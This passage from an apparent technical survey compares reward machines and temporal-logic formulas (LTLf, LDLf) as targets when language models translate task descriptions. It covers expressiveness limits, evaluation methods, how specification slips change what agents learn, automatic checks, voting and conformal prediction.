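Formulas can express some repeated rewards concisely. One robot task in the paper by Li and colleagues gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent holds up a red box. The machine needs only the self-loop (1, 1, held, 1), and the pair (1 : F(held ∧ *final*)) is just as short. Another of their machines subtracts 1 for every step until the agent leaves a pool of lava, and the pair (−1 : G lava) expresses the same reward. But the translation tests described earlier asked models only for formulas, so the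 scores don't show how well models would write such pairs.

Reward machines in their general form can express more than formula-reward pairs, which can give only a fixed reward. A state's reward function can, for example, give more reward the closer the agent is to the door.

### Every second visit

Suppose an agent should earn a reward on every second visit to a charging station, and v is true on each visit. Two tuples are enough:

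```
(1, 2, v, 0)
(2, 1, v, 1)
```

No LTLf formula is true exactly when the latest step is an even-numbered visit. Traces in which v is true at every step and no other proposition ever is differ only in length. Boker and colleagues prove that a formula with temporal operators nested n deep has the same truth value on all such traces longer than n steps, so it cannot distinguish even lengths from odd ones beyond that point.

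The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works up. A part without temporal operators depends only on the first step, which is the same in every trace. X φ depends on the value of φ one step later, on a trace of the same kind that is one step shorter. If φ has the same value on all traces longer than n steps, then X φ has the same value on all traces longer than n + 1 steps. The same is true of φ U ψ, which depends on the values of φ and ψ on the remaining parts of the trace. Each level of nesting therefore adds at most one step before the value stops changing. The correct answer for the charging station never stops changing, because the reward is due after 100 visits, not after 101, and again after 102.

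A formula can still count up to a fixed limit. If no episode has more than 100 visits, an LTLf formula can express the task, but its operators must be nested at least 99 deep to distinguish 99 visits from 100.

This is one case of a general result. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that LTLf can express exactly the sets of traces that star-free regular expressions describe. An ordinary regular expression combines labels by sequence, by choice and with a star, which means "any number of repetitions". A star-free expression has no star but can use a complement, meaning "every trace except these". It can still describe some repetition, such as "v at every step", which is the complement of "a step without v somewhere", but it cannot describe "any number of pairs of visits". DFAs, and therefore reward machines, can represent every regular expression.

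LTLf can express a DFA's set of traces if the smallest DFA for that set is counter-free, meaning that whenever several repetitions of a sequence of labels lead from a state back to itself, one repetition does too. The charging-station machine isn't counter-free, because two visits lead from state 1 back to state 1 but one visit doesn't.

Less obviously, LTLf also can't express the Loop task, which GPT-4o and o3 wrote correctly every time. Suppose an agent keeps visiting the triangles in the order green, red, blue instead of red, green, blue. On its first circuit only the red visit counts, and on its second the green and blue visits complete the round. The agent should therefore earn a reward only when it has completed an even number of circuits, and no LTLf formula can express that condition. A loop over two places, such as coffee and office, doesn't cause this problem.

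### Logics that close the gap

Regular expressions can describe the Loop task in one line. Here ";" means "followed by", and r, g and b stand for the three triangles:

```
( (!r)* ; r ; (!g)* ; g ; (!b)* ; b )*
```

The trace so far matches this expression exactly when the latest step completes a round. *LTL and Beyond* allows regular expressions in its pairs, so pairing this expression with a reward of 1 gives the correct machine.

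De Giacomo and Vardi introduced linear dynamic logic on finite traces, LDLf, to combine regular expressions with the convenience of logic. Its main operator, ⟨ρ⟩φ, is true if some stretch of the trace starting at the current step matches the expression ρ and φ holds where that stretch ends. LDLf also has "and" and "not", which ordinary regular expressions lack. Every LTLf formula and every regular expression translates into LDLf in linear time, and LDLf can express everything a DFA can. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) states that deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf, so LDLf's extra expressive power doesn't put this problem in a harder complexity class. *LTL and Beyond* also mentions LTL-RE, which is as expressive as LDLf and has a friendlier syntax.

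With any of these languages, a list of pairs can reproduce every reward machine whose rewards are plain numbers. The traces on which the machine outputs a given reward form a regular set, so one pair per reward value is enough. The translation tests described earlier provide no evidence on whether language models can write LDLf as well as they write LTL.

### Counting without a limit

There are some tasks that neither notation can express. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) describes a grid world in which the agent has to observe the letter A some number of times, then B once, then C as many times as it observed A. The sequence B, C, C, C should earn a reward after three As but not after four, so the automaton needs a different state for each count. If the number of As has no limit, no finite set of states is enough.

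Bester and colleagues add a counter to the reward machine. Each arrow can test whether the counter is zero and change its value. The machine for this task then has only two non-terminal states, one that counts up on A and one that counts down on C. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any computer program. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack instead, which allows tasks such as closing doors in the reverse of the order the agent opened them.

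In practice, episodes usually have a maximum length, which also limits the count. An ordinary reward machine with about 100 states would work for up to 50 As. But the counter version is far shorter, and Bester and colleagues show that a language model can write such machines from English descriptions. Adding two fields to each tuple can therefore extend the direct route to counter machines.

Neither notation can express what the agent could have done. De Giacomo and Vardi note that linear-time logics describe only what actually happens. A reward machine also reads a single trace, so it can't reward an agent for always being able to return to the door unless the labelling function reports whether a route back exists.

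### Which tasks favour which route

The number of different rewards affects length less than whether the rewards depend on a shared stage. Suppose an agent can visit ten places in any order and earns a different amount for its first visit to each. Ten pairs of the form (rᵢ : ¬pᵢ U (pᵢ ∧ *final*)), whose formulas total 60 symbols, can express this, while a single machine would need 5,120 arrows. Each reward depends on only one place, so no formula has to repeat another. If the places must be visited in a fixed order, every formula has to repeat the earlier stages, while the machine needs only ten arrows.

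On length and expressive power alone, writing a formula suits tasks with many independent requirements, though a model that writes a small machine for each requirement can match it. Writing the automaton directly suits tasks whose rewards or penalties change from stage to stage. It also suits tasks that repeat a round of three or more places, unless the model is allowed to write regular expressions. For a plain sequence with one reward at the end, the automaton and the formula are both short, and neither has a clear advantage.

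## Tests in which only the notation changes

When length doesn't favor either route, the choice depends on which notation a model writes correctly more often. The scores reported so far don't show which one that is, because they come from different models and tasks, and researchers used different definitions of correctness.

### Five ways to score an output

Suppose the reference answer for the key task is the formula that ignores early visits to the door:

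```
Reference:          F(k & F d) & F(c & F d) & G !a
Reordered:          G !a & F(c & F d) & F(k & F d)
Strict:             (!d U k) & (!d U c) & F d & G !a
Misplaced bracket:  F(k & F d) & F(c & F d & G !a)
```

The last three lines are possible model outputs. The table shows how each would do on four tests if at most one proposition holds at each step. The fifth method, a model as judge, could accept or reject the strict formula, because the English sentence allows that reading.

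| Output | Same text | Equivalent | Same traces, up to 3 steps | Same traces, up to 4 steps | Trained agent completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict | no | no | yes | no | yes, if it can avoid the door until it has both items |
| Misplaced bracket | no | no | yes | no | yes, unless its best route to the card sets off the alarm |

Exact text match is the strictest test and takes the least work to run. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had models translate English into ATL, a temporal logic about what groups of agents can achieve. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reproduced the reference formula in 21.3% of cases, even though the comparison ignored spacing, capital letters and the choice of operator symbols. The score rose to 69.4% when formulas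 that a model judged to have the same meaning also counted as correct. Text match would work even less well for automata written directly, because state numbers are arbitrary. A model that numbers the card state 2 and the key state 3 has written the same machine as one that swaps those numbers, but the text differs.

Equivalence checking avoids this problem, but its verdict is reliable only if the reference formula is correct. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, audited four datasets for testing translation into LTL. They removed 18 pairs (5.7%) because the reference formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. In one dataset, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

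Saha and colleagues found another 60 pairs in two of the datasets, 31% of the total, that contain the same ambiguity as the key task. The references consistently allow the early visit, but Saha and colleagues argue that a writer who includes the word "first" means to rule it out. On one dataset, removing the ambiguous pairs raised the accuracy of ordinary prompting with five examples from 76.5% to 97.4%, so most of the failures had apparently come from interpreting the sentence differently from the reference. AdaRule, a system that learns translation rules from training pairs, had scored highest on the full dataset with 78.9%, probably because it had learned which interpretation the references used, but it reached only 81.6% on the reduced one.

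Comparing traces up to a set length gives partial credit. Saha and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, which is the number of traces that exactly one of two formulas accepts, divided by the number that at least one accepts. With at most one proposition per step, the reference and the strict formula accept the same two traces of up to three steps, so their distance is 0. With a limit of four steps, the reference accepts 26 traces and the strict formula accepts 22 of those, so the distance is 0.15. With a limit of five, the counts are 208 and 152, and the distance is 0.27. The distance approaches two thirds as the limit grows, because the door comes last in only a third of the orders in which key, card and door can first appear. A small distance can therefore mean that two formulas are nearly the same or that the limit was low.

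When no reference exists, researchers may check a formula using a single trace. Saha and colleagues translated sections of Virginia's driving code and showed human raters one of the shortest traces that violated each formula. For 89 of 106 sections, most raters agreed that the trace broke the law. On the key task, this check would not distinguish the reference, the strict formula and the formula with the misplaced bracket, because the shortest violating traces have one step and all three agree on every one-step trace.

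A language model can judge outputs that use different proposition names, which an equivalence checker can't match up, but models vary widely as judges. Aruta and colleagues compared six of them with two human experts on 598 translations, deliberately including many on which the judges disagreed. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.59, GPT-5.4 reached 0.24 and GPT-5.2 reached 0.16. The two GPT models rejected translations mostly because of renamed propositions, such as `patient_discharged` instead of `discharged`, which the experts accepted. For a reward machine, the stricter judgement would be reasonable, because if the labelling function outputs `discharged`, a transition that requires `patient_discharged` never fires.

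The choice of judge affected which model scored higher. With Llama as the judge, GPT-5.4 and a small fine-tuned model scored about the same, at 85.6% and 84.4% respectively. Averaged over all six judges, the small model led by five points.

A judge also has to understand the notation it reads. Danso and colleagues asked models whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. The models recognised 56% of the satisfying traces and 59% of the violating ones with a minimal prompt, not much better than guessing. They recognised 78% and 81% when the formulas and traces were written as Python objects. But adding a formula to an English description may not help. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) presented seven temporal patterns to models in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. No version was reliably easier for the models.

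A trained agent's success depends on much more than the specification. With the expert-written machines that Parac and Ardon used for training, the robot arm closed and locked both the drawer and the window 53% of the time with labels from a vision-language model and 97% with true labels. In the 3D room, agents succeeded at the Safety task only 58% of the time even with true labels. An agent can therefore score poorly even when its machine is correct, and the table shows that it can also score well when its formula is wrong.

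### Descriptions of strings in several notations

No published study seems to have given models the same task descriptions and compared the formulas they write with the automata they write. Several studies keep the task fixed but vary the notation in other ways.

In *NILE*, Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026) collected 2,280 student-written descriptions of 11 formal languages, which are sets of strings. Six are regular, so a finite automaton can recognise them. The other five are context-free and require counting without a limit. The model gpt-oss-120b translated each description into a classical notation, using regular expressions for the regular languages and grammars for the others. It also translated each description into NILE, a notation the researchers designed to follow the wording of English descriptions.

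One of the languages contains the strings over a, b and c in which every a is directly followed by a b. The regular expression (b+c+ab)\* builds these strings out of pieces. The NILE expression is closer to the English description: for every position i, if there is an a at i, there is a b at i + 1. The LTLf formula G(a → X b) has the same structure as the NILE expression.

The researchers discarded 240 submissions that had no plausible meaning or weren't natural language. They counted a translation as correct if it matched any plausible reading of the description, and separately checked whether it followed the description's structure.

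| | Classical notation | NILE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, regular languages (1,296 descriptions) | 89.9% | 97.1% |
| Correct, context-free languages (744) | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| Correct, all (2,040) | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| Correct and close to the wording, all | 24.2% | 85.4% |

NILE's lead was larger on the three regular languages that the researchers had not used to design the prompts, where it scored 96.8%, compared with 82.7% for regular expressions.

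However, the NILE prompt contained 62 examples, while the classical ones had at most ten, on the grounds that models already know those notations. When the researchers later added two examples for constructs they had missed, NILE's score on the held-back context-free languages rose from 71% to 86%. The extra examples could therefore explain much of NILE's lead. If a notation's closeness to the wording does help, that would favour formulas for rules like the one above and automata for instructions that describe a task stage by stage. The study provides no evidence of this for automata, because the model never wrote one.

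Kneisel and colleagues also checked each translation against the intended language to decide whether the student's description was right. With the classical notations, 93.8% of these verdicts were correct, although only 80.0% of the translations were. A wrong translation of a wrong description usually still leads to the correct verdict, "wrong". A test with only yes-or-no answers can hide many errors in the same way.

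### Temporal logic in words, symbols and code

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, trained a model to write temporal logic in English keywords such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which a parser converts into LTL. On a test set covering 13 technical domains, 27.8% of the resulting formulas were equivalent to the reference, compared with 16.7% for a version that wrote LTL symbols directly. Only the keyword version had grammar-restricted decoding, but this can explain only part of the gap, since that version scored 25.3% without it. GraFT and LTLGUARD both use such decoding for raw LTL, although the paper states that this isn't feasible.

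Keywords don't make a formula's structure easier to see. The notation defined in the paper has no brackets, so F(k ∧ F d) and F k ∧ F d both become "eventually, k and eventually, d". The first requires the door after the key, and the second allows any order. The actual program presumably uses brackets, because its repair step can insert missing ones. Even so, misplaced scope was the most common error, at 41%, in a sample of 100 wrong formulas that had passed all the automatic checks.

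Code makes the scope explicit, as in the Python format that Danso and colleagues tested. *LTLCodeGen* (2025) also has a model write code that builds the formula, and it did better on three sets of robot instructions than NL2LTL, in which the model writes the formula directly. Most of NL2LTL's failures were syntax errors that three retries didn't fix or formulas that didn't match the instruction.

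These studies compare ways of writing the same formula. They suggest that a model's poor score at writing temporal-logic formulas may reflect the notation as much as the model's understanding of the task.

### One state machine in two formats

Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) ran a similar comparison with state machines in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* They gave models an LTL specification and asked for a machine that satisfies it, a problem called reactive synthesis. The specification divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the machine controls. The machine must choose outputs so that the formula holds whatever inputs arrive.

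Synthesis is generally harder than translating a formula into an automaton. Synthesis tools typically start with that translation and then have to find a winning strategy in a game against the environment. Synthesis is easier in one respect, because many different machines can satisfy the same formula. For example, a machine that issues a grant at every step satisfies "every request is eventually granted", whereas an automaton for that formula has to accept exactly the traces that satisfy it.

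The test used 433 specifications from a 2025 synthesis competition, all of which have a solution. The symbolic tool ltlsynt produced solutions for 396 of them. A checker verified 354 of these solutions and ran out of time on the other 42. GPT-5 tried each specification once in each of two formats, SMV and AIGER. SMV describes a machine using named variables and a rule for each variable's next value, while AIGER describes it as a circuit of AND gates and memory cells identified by number.

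| Outcome for GPT-5 | SMV | AIGER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 229 | 150 |
| Syntax error | 51 | 145 |
| Violates the specification | 40 | 48 |
| Ran out of tokens before answering | 72 | 90 |
| Checker ran out of time | 41 | 0 |

GPT-5 solved 79 more problems in SMV than in AIGER, mostly because of syntax. Among the answers that parsed and the checker could decide, 85% were correct in SMV and 76% in AIGER. If the 41 undecided SMV answers were all wrong, the SMV figure would fall to 74%, and SMV would have no advantage beyond syntax and length. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 50 problems in SMV and four in AIGER when it could retry for ten minutes per problem without feedback.

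GPT-5 is more than a year old, and Egolf and colleagues limited it to 16,384 output tokens at a medium reasoning setting, so current models would probably solve more. The gap between the formats might also shrink, since newer models make fewer syntax errors. Still, GPT-5 did about 50% better in one format than in the other when asked for the same kind of machine. If researchers compared the two routes using only one automaton format and one formula format, they couldn't tell whether the route or the format caused the difference.

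### How a fair comparison could work

A fair test would therefore need at least two formats for each route. The direct route could use one list of tuples for the whole task and separate lists for its parts, and the formula route could use formulas as text and formulas as Python constructors. The same model would write all four, with the same token limit and number of retries. Any worked examples in the prompt should show the same tasks solved in each format. Schön and colleagues follow a similar rule within the formula route. They give all their translators the same input and score them with the same code, although only the general-purpose models also get rules and examples in the prompt.

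Both routes should also use the same meaningful proposition names. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) found that models benefit from informative names, as in Rains → WetStreet instead of p1 → p2. A test that gave one route `has_key` and the other `prop_1` would partly measure the effect of the names.

The English descriptions are harder to get right. Sentences generated from formulas, like those of Bayat and colleagues, may favour the formula route, and sentences written from a state diagram may favour the direct one. One solution is to show people recordings of successful and failed episodes and ask them to describe the task. Other people could then list the plausible readings of each description, so that a model gets credit for any of them, as in the NILE study. For the key task, the results should also show how often each route led to the strict reading, because the notation may influence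 which reading a model uses.

The tasks should vary formula size and automaton size separately, because a test with only any-order tasks would tend to favour the formula route, and one with only stage-by-stage rewards the direct route. Tasks that LTLf can't express, such as the three-triangle Loop, need a separate category.

A program would score the outputs by converting each one into a complete reward machine and checking that it gives the same rewards as the reference on every trace. This requires fixed rules for turning accepted traces into rewards and for ending episodes, and a compiler set to interpret formulas over finite traces. Malformed outputs should count as failures, but their number should be reported separately, because a retry can often fix them.

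The test also needs enough tasks to detect a difference between the routes. Because both routes attempt the same tasks, only those on which one succeeds and the other fails show which is better. With 30 such tasks, one route must succeed on at least 21 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the routes disagree on 15% of tasks, getting 30 disagreements would take 200 tasks, compared with the 12 that Parac and Ardon used. Researchers could then train agents on the incorrect machines, with true labels, to find out how many of the errors affect the agents' behavior.

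## What a small mistake does, and how it is caught

How much an error matters depends on which traces the specification wrongly accepts or rejects, and on whether the agent has a reason to produce them. The key task is small enough to work this out by hand. Here, early visits to the door don't count. If at most one proposition holds at each step, a correct specification accepts 26 traces of up to four steps.

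### One slip at a time

Suppose a model writing the automaton leaves out the transition from *card* to *both*. An agent that already has the card then gets no credit for picking up the key, and the machine rejects the 13 of the 26 traces in which the card comes first. The agent can still earn the reward by fetching the key first, so it will learn to do that even if the card is closer. If it needs the card to get to the key, it never earns anything. If it can put things down, it may also learn to carry the key to the door, drop it and pick it up again, because picking it up there produces the label {k, d}, which still leads from *card* to *done*.

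The transition could also go to the wrong state. If it leads to *key*, the agent has to pick up the card again. If it leads to *done*, and the machine gives a reward for entering *done*, the agent learns to fetch the card and then the key, but never goes to the door. In the tuple format, the same mistake gives (3, 0, k & !d & !a, 0), which ends the episode with no reward, so the agent learns to avoid fetching the card first.

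Overlapping guards have no effect until a label satisfies both of them. Suppose the last line for *both* is (4, 0, d, 1), without "!a". If the agent reaches the door and sets off the alarm in the same step, that step satisfies the guards of both this line and (4, 0, a, 0). Both arrows lead to state 0, but only one gives a reward, so whether the agent gets it depends on which line the program reads first.

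Now suppose the model writes a formula and loses the order:

```
F k & F c & F d & G !a
```

This accepts every correct trace and 40 wrong ones. The agent learns the shortest route through the three places, in any order. If it passes the door on its way to the key and the card, it never goes back to the door.

A different slip puts key and card in the same step:

```
F(k & c & F d) & G !a
```

If the two items lie in different places, no possible trace satisfies the formula, and the agent never receives a reward. But the formula is wrong only because k means "picks up the key". If k meant "is carrying the key", like the `has_key` function in *ARM-FM*, and c were defined the same way, the formula would be a reasonable translation.

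Real translation systems make similar errors. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its system's mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o put "stay there" outside the F, which gives F(monument_3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument_3. This formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the first step, so a robot that starts anywhere else fails immediately.

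The table counts the errors for these slips and a few others, again with at most one proposition per step.

| Slip | Correct traces rejected (of 26) | Wrong traces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton: no transition from *card* to *both* | 13 | 0 |
| Automaton: that transition leads to *key* | 12 | 0 |
| Automaton: that transition leads to *done* and pays | 0 | 52 |
| Automaton: guards overlap on {d, a} | 0 | 0 |
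| Automaton: no transition from *both* to *done* | 26 | 0 |
| Formula: F k ∧ F c ∧ F d ∧ G ¬a | 0 | 40 |
| Formula: F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F c ∧ G ¬a | 0 | 11 |
| Formula: F(k ∧ c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a | 26 | 0 |
| Formula: F(k ∧ F d) ∧ F(c ∧ F d ∧ G ¬a) | 0 | 3 |

### Whether formula slips do more damage

The table gives little support to the idea that a mistake in an automaton spoils some paths while a mistake in a formula changes the whole task. Leaving out the automaton's arrow from *both* to *done* ruins the task completely, while the misplaced bracket in the last row's formula adds only three wrong traces.

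The harm from a faulty arrow in an automaton depends on how many paths use it. If the task is to visit ten places in any order, the automaton has 5,120 arrows and each order uses ten of them, so the average arrow lies on one order in 512. If one arrow is missing, the agent can nearly always take another route. But if a formula omits F p₄, every agent learns to skip the fourth place. A single mistake therefore does less harm in an automaton than in a formula when the task has many alternative routes, although a model that writes 5,120 arrows also has far more opportunities to make one. In a fixed-order task, every arrow lies on the only path, so one omission ruins the task.

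Whether the machine wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects a trace probably matters more than the notation. Because an agent seeks reward, it tends to find a wrongly accepted trace if that trace is shorter than the correct ones. A wrongly rejected trace often only makes it take a detour. By this measure, the 11 wrongly accepted traces in the seventh row are worse than the 13 wrongly rejected ones in the first, at least if the door is closer than the card.

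### What a program can check without knowing the task

Some slips are visible in the specification itself. For an automaton, a program can check that:

- every state and input named in a transition has been declared;
- no label satisfies two guards that lead to different states or pay different rewards;
- every label satisfies some guard;
- the agent can reach every state, and can still reach a reward from every state that isn't a deliberate failure.

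These are standard checks in other fields where language models write state machines. *Guiding LLM-based Smart Contract Generation with Finite State Machine* (2025) checks the declarations, then converts the machine to a graph to check its logic. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) uses a model checker to look for unreachable states and for deadlocks, which are states with no way out. Egolf and colleagues tested whether GPT-5's machines were deterministic by running two copies of each on the same inputs. If the copies could reach different states, the model checker returned a sequence of inputs that led them there.

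Checking the guards for the key task takes only 64 tests, one for each label in each running state. The check for missing cases works only in formats that require self-loops to be written out, and the tuples of Li and colleagues allow them to be omitted. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) treats a machine with uncovered inputs as invalid and adds a step that completes it.

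A parser finds syntax errors in a formula, and grammar-constrained decoding prevents them. A program can then compile the formula and check the automaton. If the automaton can't reach an accepting state, the formula is unsatisfiable. If every state it can reach after at least one step is accepting, the formula is always true. Both errors happen in practice. For example, one of the 107 formulas that Saha and colleagues finally obtained for Virginia's driving code was always true.

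These checks are much stronger if the program is also given a few facts about the environment. The formula F(k ∧ c ∧ F d) ∧ G ¬a passes because it is satisfiable, but it becomes unsatisfiable once the program adds the fact that the agent can't pick up both items in one step. Similarly, the automaton without the arrow from *card* to *both* passes because {k, d} still leads out of *card*. If k and d can't hold together, *card* is a dead end. Another common mistake is to write F(k → F d) instead of F(k ∧ F d). F(k → F d) is true if there is any step on which the agent doesn't pick up the key, and the first step is normally one. The check for always-true formulas misses this mistake too, unless the program is given the fact that the agent doesn't start by picking up the key.

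With such facts, these checks find four of the nine slips in the table: the two missing arrows, the overlap, and the formula that requires both items at once. They miss all four slips that make a specification accept wrong traces, because a specification can be consistent and still reward the wrong thing.

Even when a checker correctly reports a contradiction, the cause can be unclear. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. Their checker found the contradiction. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as saying that there are never any requests. The formulas still contradicted each other, but now because of the translation error. With two other wordings, one version of the system joined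 the three formulas with "or" instead of "and", which removed the contradiction.

A person can also write part of what they intend as separate rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, check whether every trace that satisfies the model's formula also satisfies each safety rule. If a trace breaks a rule, the checker returns it as a counterexample and a language model revises the formula. For the key task, the rule G ¬a would expose the misplaced bracket, because the trace {a}, {k}, {c}, {d} satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. The check works equally well on an automaton that the model wrote directly.

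In the paper's test with 300 navigation tasks, all of GPT-4's first formulas broke a rule, and none did after an average of 7.8 rounds of repair. The initial failure rate makes the translations look worse than they were, because even a perfect translation of "go to the door" fails the check if it doesn't imply a rule such as "never touch the alarm". A repair can also satisfy the rules by changing the task. In the paper's example, the initial formula requires the car to go straight for 200 metres. The repaired formula replaces this requirement with a clause of the form F p ∨ G ¬p, which is always true and so requires nothing. An unsatisfiable formula would also pass every rule, because it accepts no traces.

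### Voting

A program that has no record of what the user intended can still sample several answers from the model and compare them. Comparing only their text isn't enough. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often two samples from the same model had the same formula structure. Of six models, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy but the lowest agreement, 37%, because it often wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

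The program therefore groups candidates by equivalence. It runs two automata side by side and searches for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other doesn't. For reward machines, it searches for a reachable pair of states and a label for which the machines give different rewards. Two six-state machines have at most 36 pairs of states, so the search is quick. The check works for both routes, and for a mixture of formulas and automata once someone has specified how acceptance turns into reward.

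*SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, applies this to robot commands. A language model explains and rephrases each command in 20 ways, and a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model writes ten formulas for each version. Spot groups the 200 formulas, and the system uses a formula from the largest group.

| Commands | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| OSM (landmarks on city maps) | 92.7% | 96.6% |
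| Cleanup World | 91.0% | 96.0% |
| DroneNav (rooms in a building, up to five constraints) | 88.4% | 98.0% |
| TabletopManip (a robot arm sorting blocks, up to five constraints) | 87.4% | 95.2% |

The gains were largest on the two harder datasets, even though their formulas compile to automata with more than 300 states on average. But the same procedure generated the training and test formulas for these datasets, so the translator was tested on formulas similar to those it was trained on. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from rephrasing.

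Wu and colleagues argue that a majority vote can give high confidence when the model is over 50% accurate. That is true if the errors are independent. If each sample is correct with probability 0.6, a majority of 101 independent samples is correct about 98% of the time. Voting fixes nearly all the errors of a model that gets each command right in 88% of its samples, but none of the errors of a model that always gets the same 12% of commands wrong, even though both are 88% accurate. On DroneNav, voting removed 9.6 of the 11.6 points of error, so most of the errors were on commands that the model usually got right.

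*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If N votes are each correct with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two of them, the share of correct votes has variance

p(1 − p)/N · (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0, this variance goes to zero as N grows, but otherwise it approaches p(1 − p)ρ. When ρ = 0.3, averaging 200 votes reduces the variance about as much as averaging three independent ones.

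Different models can still make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Voting should work somewhat better for formulas and automata, because they can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the group of correct answers can win with well under half the votes.

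On some requirements, though, most samples are wrong. Only 17% of the formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa collected were correct for the requirement that permits a manual override except under two conditions, and four of the six models got it wrong all five times. For another requirement, which allows only the user who started a call to talk while the others listen, 27% were correct, and many of the rest covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Voting would probably fail on both. It looks more promising on three other requirements, where about two thirds of the formulas were correct and every model succeeded at least once.

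Parac and Ardon's results allow a rough estimate of how much voting would help with automata. When Gemma-4-31B had to write a single machine, it scored 72.5% without a vote, and nearly all its failures came from three tasks that it got wrong in all ten samples. A vote among the ten samples would therefore have given the right machine for nine of the 12 tasks, or 75%, which is hardly better.

GPT-4o failed the Logic task five times, each time with one wrong transition. If the wrong transition was different each time, voting on each transition separately would have produced a correct machine, provided the states of the five machines were first matched up. Nobody seems to have tried this.

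Weaker models benefit from extra samples if there is a way to pick out a correct one. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, wrote correct formulas 69% of the time, much less often than GPT-5.2. But each model wrote a correct formula for 14 of the 15 requirements at least once in five tries.

Rewording a requirement and voting on the translations can also fail to help a weak model. Andresel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B three versions of "every message is eventually delivered". Without help, it translated all three wrongly, two of them as G F delivered, so that wrong formula would have won a vote. With retrieved examples, restricted decoding and parser feedback, it mistranslated only "No message is left undelivered", and a vote would have corrected that error. These tests are tiny, but they show that voting favors the model's most common translation,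 whether or not it is right.

For the key task, voting selects the more common of the two readings. If the groups are nearly equal in size, asking the person who wrote the sentence would be better.

### A guarantee with conditions

Sundarsingh and colleagues try to ask only when necessary. Their system builds a formula one symbol at a time, sampling GPT-4o ten times for each operator or proposition. It treats the share of samples that give an answer as the model's confidence in that answer. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to turn these scores into sets of answers with a known chance of containing the right one.

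The method needs calibration tasks with known formulas. Each task's score is 1 minus the lowest share of the samples that the correct symbol got at any step, from either GPT-4o or a second model, DeepSeek-V3. With 200 calibration tasks and a target of 95%, the threshold q is the 191st smallest score. On a new task, the system keeps every symbol with a share of at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.8 and the formula so far is `F(k &`. If seven samples continue with F and three with d, both symbols stay in the set. The system then queries DeepSeek-V3 in the same way and keeps only the symbols that both models support. If more than one symbol is left, the user chooses. If none is left, or the right one is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

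The theorem states that the formula is correct with probability at least 95%, or whatever target the user set. It has three main conditions:

- New tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, and each is drawn independently.
- The user picks the right symbol whenever it is on offer.
- The number of samples and the rule for merging synonyms stay the same after calibration.

The guarantee also holds only on average over tasks, not for any particular formula. A formula counts as "correct" if it matches how the people who wrote the calibration formulas would interpret the sentence. If they allowed early visits to the door and the user doesn't, the guarantee doesn't protect the user from a formula that allows them.

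| Target | Success, familiar tasks | Formulas needing the user | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Formulas needing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The results closely match the targets on familiar tasks, which involve moving and carrying things. Always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave 87.4% on a similar set. The second model mostly saves the user time. Without it, 30% to 37% of the formulas needed a person.

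The unfamiliar tasks involve sending messages, talking to people and exploring. At the 99% target, 15.5% of the translations failed, but the system asked the user for help with only 6% of the formulas. A low rate of questions therefore doesn't show that the system is translating a new kind of task correctly. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a later conformal method, also has a model translate the finished formula back into English and a judge score how well that English matches the original sentence.

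### Traces on which the candidates differ

When candidate formulas disagree, comparing their automata can identify exactly which traces they disagree on. NeuroSTAR, Saha and colleagues' system, starts with four formulas, two each from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 at different levels of randomness, and compiles each into a DFA. For each candidate, it then builds one automaton for the traces that only that candidate accepts, and another for the traces that the candidate rejects but at least one other accepts.

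It selects up to five short traces from each of these, which together use as many of the automaton's transitions as possible. Kimi K2.5 reads each trace and decides whether it fits the English description. The generators receive these verdicts and all the candidates, then revise their formulas. The process ends when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most central of them is close enough to another.

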